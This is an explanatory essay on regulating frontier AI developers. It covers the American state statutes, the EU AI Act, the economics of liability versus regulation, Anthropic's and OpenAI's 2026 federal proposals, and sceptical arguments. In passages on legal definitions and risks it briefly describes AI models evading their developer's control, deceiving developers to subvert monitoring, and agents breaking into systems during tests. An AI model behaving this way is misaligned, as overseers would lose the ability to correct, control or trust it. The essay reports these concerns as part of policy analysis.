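# Government Regulation of Frontier AI Developers: The Case for It, Its Limits and How Much Is Appropriate

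## What it means to regulate AI developers, and which rules exist

Frontier AI regulation is law that binds the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, as distinct from law on how people use those models. California enacted the first American statute of this kind only in September 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026.

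"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the frontier moves, legislators usually identify it by two proxies, the computation used to train a model and the developer's revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses both. In the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (elementary calculations, measured in FLOP), including those used for later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

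A model's developer is the company that trains it, and its deployer is the company or person that puts it to use, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it trains a model and offers it to the public in ChatGPT. The American state laws use "deploy" more narrowly, to mean that a developer makes a model available to others.

Much AI law regulates how AI is used. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for instance, covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and health care. The state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Such rules suit harms that appear in a single setting. For example, a rejected job applicant can complain, and an employment regulator already knows how to recognize discrimination.

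Rules on developers target harms that aren't tied to a particular setting. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere.

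A hospital that rents access to a model can do little about these risks, because it cannot remove a dangerous ability or inspect the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Some of the risks also arise before a model has any customers. Thieves may copy its weights, or the developer's own staff may give it wide access to company systems. California's SB 53 therefore also covers internal use. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risk from such use, normally every three months.

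However, a duty attached to the model burdens all of its uses, including the harmless ones. Legislators also have to guess which abilities will matter before anyone knows how customers will use them.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Most of the instruments below are *ex ante* rules, meaning duties that apply before harm occurs. The instruments are ordered roughly by how much of the decision each takes away from the developer.

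Disclosure rules leave developers the most discretion, since they make their own decisions and only have to publish them. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. The state doesn't prescribe danger thresholds or safeguards, but it does require the company to follow its own framework, and the company can be fined if it doesn't. The company may change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

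Incident reporting informs a public body of failures, including those a company would prefer to keep quiet. Under the New York State Senate's final text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once it has reasonable grounds to believe one has occurred. Illinois also allows 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

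The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. In all three reporting regimes, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts when a catastrophic risk has materialized, with its thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The one category that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test built to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If AI agents broke into a company's network and did $100 million of damage without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it unless that kind of deception was involved. New York's enforcement office can add reporting requirements by rule, which could narrow the gap there.

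In an independent audit, someone outside the company checks its claims. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require one. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315), each large developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require them to be read on its premises and without note-taking. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers the company's internal controls and its compliance with the Act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure,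 so a company could pass by faithfully following a lax framework.

Regulation can require that models be tested. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers may run these tests themselves. A stricter rule would have the tests run by government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both already test frontier models, but no statute in either country requires developers to submit them.

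Under an approval regime, or licensing, a company may not train or release a model until an authority consents. Most countries treat new medicines this way. China comes closest to this in AI. Before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessment covers forbidden content more than weapons or loss of control, so it is a precedent for requiring approval more than for using approval to reduce catastrophic risk.

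From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the administrative costs. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and a company that fails to file it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a licence, but neither state's statute makes acceptance of the statement depend on a finding that the model is safe.

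The strongest regulatory instrument is an order requiring a developer to halt. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The European Commission already has a similar power to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

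Unlike all of these, liability is an *ex post* instrument, which applies after harm has occurred. An injured person sues, a court awards damages, and the prospect of paying them is supposed to make companies careful beforehand. No agency has to judge a model in advance. But a catastrophe may cost more than a company owns. A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes is "judgment-proof", and the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little.

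The state laws mostly separate the two approaches. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations of their frontier acts. California leaves civil penalties to its Attorney General but lets covered employees sue over retaliation, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. All three statutes preserve existing legal remedies, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. In Congress, two bills listed by Crowell & Moring, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would create new grounds for suing over hacking by AI agents.

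### The law in early December 2026

The three state statutes define a frontier model and a large developer in almost the same words, so the table gives the thresholds once.

| Law | Who it covers | What they must do | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers that place such models on the EU market; extra duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright law, publish a summary of training data; with systemic risk, also test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | European Commission, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
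| California: SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each model; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| California: SB 813 | AI auditors that seek designation by the state; no duty on developers to hire one | Meet criteria that the state must set by 1 January 2028; report annually once designated | Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation |
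| California: AB 1405 | People and firms that offer or conduct certain AI audits | Register from 1 January 2029; meet standards of independence | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
| New York: RAISE Act, in effect 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Framework and reports as in SB 53; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement and share the costs of oversight | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
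| Illinois: SB 315 | As in SB 53 | File a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027; framework and annual independent audit from 1 January 2028; report incidents within 72 hours; protect whistleblowers | Attorney General; the state's emergency management agency | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| US federal government | No frontier statute | No frontier-specific duties | No frontier regulator | None |
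| United Kingdom | No frontier statute and no government bill for one | No frontier-specific duties; existing law applies sector by sector | No frontier regulator | None |
| China: generative AI measures of 2023 | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China; no compute threshold | Follow rules on content, training data and labelling; for services that can influence public opinion, a security assessment and a filing | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |

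Much of the American law in the table has not yet taken effect. SB 53 is the only one of the state laws whose framework duties already bind developers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act's final version on 27 March 2026, but the codified section in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), which the site checked on 24 October, still gives 1 January 2027 as its starting date. California's two auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, do not require developers to undergo audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a registry of auditors, and the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly states that hiring an auditor is not a condition of doing business.

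For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, while New York's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, or 0.015% of revenue. New York originally set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, and those figures still circulate. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* attributes the reduction to the amendment that aligned the law with SB 53. A state can pursue several violations at once, but fines of this size are unlikely to outweigh the value of releasing a frontier model early. If the state laws change behaviour, publicity and the risk of an investigation will probably matter more than the fines.

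The three statutes are alike, which is partly what the companies wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and it passed the Illinois House unanimously. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another's laws until a national standard exists in practice. He wants the common core to consist of published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with highly technical reviews left to federal experts. He has a point about the reviews, since few states could staff a laboratory able to test a frontier model. OpenAI also clearly stands to benefit, because one standard is cheaper to follow than fifty and this one starts from existing practice. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that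 the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

Federal action so far has largely targeted the states. A December 2025 executive order told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override, or "preempt", some state AI laws that conflict with it. A federal "ceiling" would preempt stricter state laws, while a "floor" would let them stand. Broadband Breakfast notes that none of the three measures is a statute, and Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither a president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law alone. A June 2026 executive order and the White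 House Accord, a voluntary agreement six companies signed in September, are not statutes either.

The states left room for a federal regime. A developer can satisfy the incident-reporting rules of California or New York by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as at least equivalent. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits.

### The political setting

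After the November 2026 midterms, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Donald Trump's administration favours federal testing and voluntary commitments but opposes binding rules on developers. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so a law regulating frontier developers needs either many Republican votes or the president's consent. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two, and the more than 40 ballot measures that voters passed concerned data centres, so the poll is weak evidence of demand for any particular safety rule. Lau and colleagues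 expect that the states may move faster than Congress, now that Democrats hold 30 governorships.

There are five positions on what governments should do. Supporters of binding safety rules argue that competing companies will take risks that endanger everyone else, and that only law can hold them all to a minimum standard. Advocates of government restraint say that officials know too little to write good rules, and that bad rules would slow a valuable technology and give governments dangerous power over it. People who suspect regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they regulate, expect the largest developers to shape any new law and use it to protect themselves. Proponents of private alternatives would rely on lawsuits, and on insurers and competing auditors, who lose money when they misjudge a risk. Others argue that ordinary regulation, such as audits and fines, cannot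 contain systems that might escape human control, so they call for bans, pauses or public control of development.

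## The case for binding safety rules

The argument for binding rules starts from externalities, the costs that a company's activity imposes on other people without compensation. A company that doesn't have to pay for all the harm it might cause takes more risk than it would if the whole loss were its own. This is true of chemical plants and banks as well as AI developers, but supporters of regulation claim that frontier AI creates an unusually large externality, and that neither customers nor courts are likely to correct it.

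### Harm to outsiders, hidden knowledge and competition

Car buyers look at crash tests and pay more for a safer car because an unsafe one endangers them too. But a firm that uses an AI model to write software loses no business if the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen. It may even prefer a model with fewer safeguards, since safeguards sometimes block legitimate requests. The people who would die in an attack have no contract with the developer and no say in how it tests its models. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil regards this externality as the core policy problem of frontier AI, yet he favours liability as the remedy. The externality is therefore a reason for the law to step in, but it doesn't settle whether the law should regulate developers or let victims sue them.

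Outsiders also know much less about a model than its developer does. The developer runs the tests, sees the failures and decides what to publish. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for federal law, recommends that companies publish enough for a reader to judge a model's risk about as well as someone with all the company's information could. Few readers could do that today. OpenAI writes in its own proposal for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that policymakers can see little of the progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. This lack of information weakens the normal reward for care, because customers won't pay a careful developer more if they can't tell which developers are careful.

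The threat of lawsuits can make this worse. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that this threat discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. An internal memo describing a danger can later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it, so fear of lawsuits gives the company a reason not to commission the memo. Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" as a way of governing these risks, since society depends largely on developers to discover them. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to do some of the investigating.

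Competition also discourages safety testing. Suppose two developers could each spend three extra months testing a new model. If both wait, neither loses customers. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, and if neither waits, both release a riskier model. Each company does better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, even if both would prefer that everyone tested. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists this race among the main reasons frontier companies underinvest in safety. Under a binding rule, a company that waits doesn't lose customers to its rival, because the rival has to wait too. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law that requires more than it does voluntarily.

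However, a law must also bind a developer's rivals to remove the pressure to race. An American rule doesn't slow developers in China, and OpenAI expects self-improving AI to increase competitive pressure between countries as well as between companies. The race argument also assumes that caution loses customers. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, claims nearly the reverse, that strong safeguards help AI spread because people won't adopt a technology they don't trust. If he is right, the market already rewards some caution, and developers need less legal pressure. But customers mostly reward safeguards that protect them. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger with virology.

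### When regulation does better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation controls a risk better: whether a public authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it in full, whether that party would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

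Inability to pay is the problem Shavell analysed most closely. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a company treats any liability above its assets as if it equalled its assets. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, even when it shouldn't, and may spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

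The same arithmetic applies to a frontier developer. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $200 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Society avoids an expected loss of $200 million (0.001 × $200 billion), twice the cost of the precaution. A company that can lose at most $10 billion avoids an expected loss of only $10 million, so it declines. The company would pay for the precaution only if it cut the risk by at least 1 percentage point, while society gains from any cut above 0.05 points.

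The result depends heavily on how much the company has to lose. A company with $100 billion at stake would break even on the precaution, and one whose owners would lose several hundred billion dollars in a bankruptcy would take it willingly. For the most valuable developers, the problem therefore arises mainly with harms in the trillions of dollars, such as a severe pandemic. A young company with little besides its investors' money would face the same problem with much smaller harms.

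The example also assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, where a company that takes proper care pays nothing. The precaution in the example would then remove the company's liability entirely, rather than just make a disaster slightly less likely. If the chance of disaster without the precaution were 2%, the company would face an expected loss of $200 million (2% of $10 billion) and would spend the $100 million to avoid it. If the chance were 0.5%, the expected loss would be $50 million and the company would still not take the precaution. Negligence therefore works best against fairly likely disasters, while the case for regulating frontier AI rests on unlikely and very large ones. Negligence also requires courts to know what proper care is, and there is little settled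 practice on how to train a frontier model safely. A regulator's safety standard could help courts decide whether a developer had taken proper care.

*Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) showed that the effect of inability to pay depends on whether a precaution makes an accident less likely, less severe or both. Many AI safeguards, such as a plan for shutting down a runaway system, mainly make an accident less severe. A company with $10 billion gains nothing from a measure that would shrink a $200 billion disaster to $50 billion, since either would bankrupt it.

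A developer may also escape a lawsuit entirely. If a terrorist used a model to design a weapon, his victims would have to find out which model he used and prove that its help made a difference. He might have consulted several models, or run a stolen copy on his own computers, where the developer would have no record of his requests. If the victims had a one-in-four chance of winning, the company in the worked example would value the precaution at $2.5 million instead of $10 million. A large enough catastrophe could also leave no working courts to hear the case.

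Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only when someone has suffered harm, while a regulator needs staff every year. The difference is large for everyday accidents, where a regulator would have to supervise millions of people, but much smaller for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. The cost per company could still be high if the regulator needs its own laboratory and highly paid researchers.

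Knowledge is the determinant that counts most against regulation. A developer understands its own model better than any official does, and Shavell notes that safety regulation is only as good as the regulator's ability to devise it. Supporters reply that governments know some things developers don't. OpenAI points out that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that no private company can replicate. A developer can find out whether its model explains a step in making a pathogen, but an official who knows how past weapons programmes failed may be better able to judge whether that step was a real obstacle. Mandatory testing with government experts would combine the two kinds of knowledge. This argument is persuasive for weapons but weaker for loss of control, where governments have no comparable secret experience.

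On balance, Shavell's framework supports regulating frontier developers without abolishing liability. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he shows formally that, for risks in general, using both is usually better than relying on either, because regulators know too little and injured people can't always collect damages. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would choose administrative regulation if they had to pick one, and would give lawsuits a useful but subsidiary role.

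Another reason to keep liability is that, as Shavell observes, a company that follows safety rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains possible. It therefore has too strong an incentive to carry on the risky activity at all. A developer could pass every required test and still build models whose remaining dangers outweigh their benefits.

Regulation may also help the companies it binds. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages useful business. If an activity benefits society more than it benefits the company, a government can do good by setting a safety standard in advance and reducing or removing liability for companies that meet it. AI used in medical research might be such an activity. But where a company already pays too little for catastrophic harm, removing its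 liability would take away one of its few remaining incentives to prevent that harm. The theory therefore supports clear standards more strongly than it supports immunity for frontier developers.

### The first full proposal for frontier models

The economic argument explains why a government might intervene but not what it should require. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full answer. Its 24 authors included academics, policy researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the paper was not wholly independent of the industry. Not every author endorsed every claim.

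Anderljung and colleagues identified three features that make frontier models hard to regulate. First, dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and a developer may fail to notice them. A rule that applied only to models with proven dangers would often come too late, so they define frontier models as ones that *could* have such capabilities. Second, it is hard to keep a released model from causing harm, a difficulty they call the deployment safety problem. Customers build a general-purpose model into many different products, and its developer can't foresee every use or block every misuse. Third, models can proliferate. Once a company publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, other people can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't practically recall the copies.

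These features affect when regulation has to apply. The danger of proliferation calls for security and a careful decision before release, while the deployment safety problem means that a single check before release isn't enough. Anderljung and colleagues therefore argue for intervention during development, at release and afterwards. Their proposal has three building blocks:

- **Standards.** Experts, companies and public bodies would together write safety requirements and update them quickly. The initial set would include risk assessments, outside scrutiny, release decisions that follow from the assessed risk, and fresh assessments when new information appears.
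- **Visibility.** Registration, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers would tell regulators what developers are building.
- **Compliance.** An authority could punish violations, or the government could license the release of frontier models and possibly their development.

The American state laws mostly provide visibility, since they let each company decide what its safety standard contains. Anderljung and colleagues expected such self-regulation to be insufficient without government involvement. They were less sure what should replace it, and warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. They also admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute. Training compute could serve as a first test of which models to cover, but better data or algorithms can produce a capable model with less compute.

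They also wrote that the models in use in 2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, so they were asking governments to prepare for a danger that had not arrived. That was a serious weakness, since legislators who try to anticipate a technology may easily regulate the wrong thing.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives this weakness as his reason for having opposed detailed rules earlier. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. When Anthropic gave itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, some of the least important items threatened to take up nearly all the compliance effort, and the list missed major risks. A law is harder to rewrite than a company's own list.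 Anthropic therefore supported only transparency laws in 2025, reasoning that disclosure would produce the evidence for more precise rules later.

Amodei says the evidence now exists, and his main example is Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that the model found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that would require testing and could block or reverse a release.

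Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would require each covered developer to start engaging an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's risk assessment. Unlike the auditors in Illinois, these evaluators would have to judge whether the models are dangerous. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random.

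Anthropic is more tentative about the power to block. It sets out options for policymakers, from fines to a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. All of them concern deployment, and none would let the government stop a training run. The framework also suggests that the agency might need a court order first, and might be barred from relying on its own view of a model's risk. Under that second limit, the agency could act only if required documents were missing, the evaluator was unsuitable or had too little time or access, or the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's had found a significant risk of catastrophe. If an evaluator honestly but wrongly cleared a dangerous model, the agency would have no grounds to block it.

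Amodei wants protection against political favouritism, and he confines the blocking power to four risks. These limits follow from his view that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments. The limits also suit Anthropic, which would be subject to the blocking power.

OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI, the federal testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has the expertise to do so. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then disclose the findings and what it did about them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

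| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Those with the most capable models; no numerical threshold |
| Main risks | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research that worsens the other three | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control and misalignment; recursive self-improvement |
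| Outside testers | Independent evaluators; a government agency could later supplement or replace them | CAISI before release; CAISI-certified assessors periodically |
| Government power over release | Options to fine, prohibit or restrict | None |
| State laws on the same risks | Remain in force unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Federal law replaces them |
| Liability | Compliance gives no immunity | No blanket safe harbour |

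OpenAI defends its position partly by saying that a slow approval process would interrupt "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive versions and learning from how people use them. It also doesn't want a single institution to act as gatekeeper, and it argues that CAISI must build up its staff, funding and credibility before taking on large responsibilities. The last reason justifies a delay, but the blueprint denies CAISI a veto even after it has become capable. OpenAI must therefore object to gatekeeping itself, and it has an obvious commercial interest in controlling its own release dates. The deadline rule would also let a government make the mandatory evaluation ineffective simply by underfunding CAISI.

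Anthropic's proposal is weaker than OpenAI's in some respects. It would rely mainly on private evaluators at first, whereas OpenAI's would bring in government experts with access to classified information. Anthropic's would also give developers 15 days to report critical incidents, far longer than New York or Illinois allows. But it would count the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt, which the state laws do not.

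By September, OpenAI had moved closer to supporting binding rules. Lehane called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had earlier declined to support, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. He wanted a duty to notify any organization when a model had breached its security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or data. This would cover some of the attacks without injuries that the state definitions miss. He wrote that governments should establish shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he did not say who could order a company to stop, and the June blueprint he referred readers to gives CAISI no such power.

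Both companies ask for rules that would bind them, which is some evidence that they believe in the risks, though critics suspect that the rules would also protect them from smaller rivals. A more immediate problem is that much of the necessary testing doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint, argues that the blueprint's most important requirements, including the risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that nobody has developed. Anthropic admits that there is no mature group of independent evaluators either. If Congress passed either plan now, it would probably lead to more disclosure at first and to dependable judgments about safety later.

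### Are the risks large enough?

The case for regulation is weakest on the size of the risk. In the worked example, the precaution was worth its $100 million cost because it lowered the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If the true figure were 0.01 points, society would gain only $20 million from the precaution, and a law requiring it would waste money. Nobody can currently measure the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

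The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives reasons for concern but no such number. It notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But it leaves open how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop an attacker, and whether AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders. It concludes that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed to cause a loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas. The report appeared in February 2026, before much of the evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI now cite.

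Sceptics question whether more capable AI will lead to catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that society will absorb AI gradually, as it did earlier technologies, and that the best defences against misuse often lie outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages. If they are right, regulating developers may improve safety less than spending the same money on secure software or disease surveillance. Anthropic and OpenAI partly agree, since both propose public spending on such defences alongside rules for developers.

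The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Anthropic sells Mythos Preview and benefits from describing it as extraordinarily powerful, but outsiders can verify vulnerabilities, and in 2026 AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems during tests. For biological weapons, Amodei writes only that the risks "may soon follow", and he expects serious risks from autonomous AI somewhat later. He thinks attackers have a strong advantage in biology and could do far more damage there, whereas in cybersecurity defenders can also use a capable model to find and repair their own software flaws. There is therefore less direct evidence for the harms that would most clearly justify strict rules.

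This uncertainty weakens the case for expensive rules more than the case for cheap ones. A test that costs $10 million pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the $200 billion disaster by 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the reduction assumed in the worked example. It can also show whether a costlier precaution is necessary. A government therefore needs only a modest belief in the risk to justify mandatory testing, provided that the tests work. It needs much stronger evidence that a particular model is dangerous to justify blocking its release, because that deprives people of whatever good the model would have done.

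## The case that regulation does more harm than good

Requiring tests and blocking releases both take time and money away from other uses, and a government can require the wrong tests or block the wrong releases. The sceptics below think it usually would, though some of them favour rules that others would reject.

### Two kinds of error

An official who decides whether a company may sell a product can err by approving a harmful product or by holding back a useful one. Milton and Rose Friedman, in *Free to Choose* (1980), argued that American drug officials fear the first mistake far more. If an approved drug kills people, newspapers report the deaths and the official's career suffers. If the official holds back a drug that would have saved lives, the people who die rarely know it could have saved them. Even a well-meaning official therefore blocks or delays too many drugs.

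*AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to AI. It predicts many costly rules, partly because of omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, and partly because governments protect small, well-organized groups at everyone else's expense. The essay also claimed that no government would seriously consider regulating misalignment, in which AI systems act against human interests on their own. That claim has since proved wrong, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control.

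A rough calculation shows how much an official's bias could matter. Suppose that releasing a model would benefit society by $12 billion over the next year but might cause the $200 billion disaster from the earlier example. If a dollar of harm counts the same as a dollar of benefit, release is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is below 6% (12 ÷ 200). An official who gives lost benefits a tenth of the weight of visible harm would block the model at any chance above 0.6%, so society would lose from a refusal whenever the chance was between 0.6% and 6%.

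However, the developer is biased in the other direction. If it would earn $3 billion from the release and could lose at most $10 billion in a disaster, it would go ahead whenever the chance of disaster was below 30%. Either the company or the government has to decide, so the Friedmans' argument counts against regulation only if the official's bias does more damage than the developer's.

AI officials may also feel more pressure to approve than drug officials do. Patients seldom hear about a medicine that never reached the market, but an AI developer and its customers can complain loudly when the government holds back a model. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes two recent cases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed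 OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Two cases prove little, but these officials seem to have worried about more than being blamed for harm.

The argument is more persuasive about delay. In the earlier example, a $10 million test paid for itself if it lowered the chance of disaster by 0.005 percentage points. If the same test delayed the release by a month, society would also lose $1 billion of benefits, and the test would have to lower the chance by about 0.5 points, a hundred times as much. The real loss is usually smaller, because people can keep using the previous model or a rival's. Legislators can reduce it further by having testers start during development or by setting them a deadline, as OpenAI's blueprint does. But a deadline also makes it more likely that a dangerous model will be released.

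### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that the law should let people experiment unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they appear. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for how governments should prepare for transformative AI, says that under this approach the government would enforce existing laws and help the AI industry write voluntary standards, but do little else. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, adds that professional and nongovernmental bodies have already developed important ethical norms for algorithmic technologies.

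Thierer's position assumes that people are bad at predicting the effects of new inventions. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press through comic books and video games to ChatGPT. He also borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that good detailed rules require local, constantly changing knowledge that no legislature can gather. Bad rules also tend to last, because changing them has become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid starting. Dickinson would therefore leave AI mostly to general law, such as negligence, contract and fraud, which courts adapt case by case. He accepts that new technology sometimes calls for legal change, but wants such change to be "rare, modest, and general".

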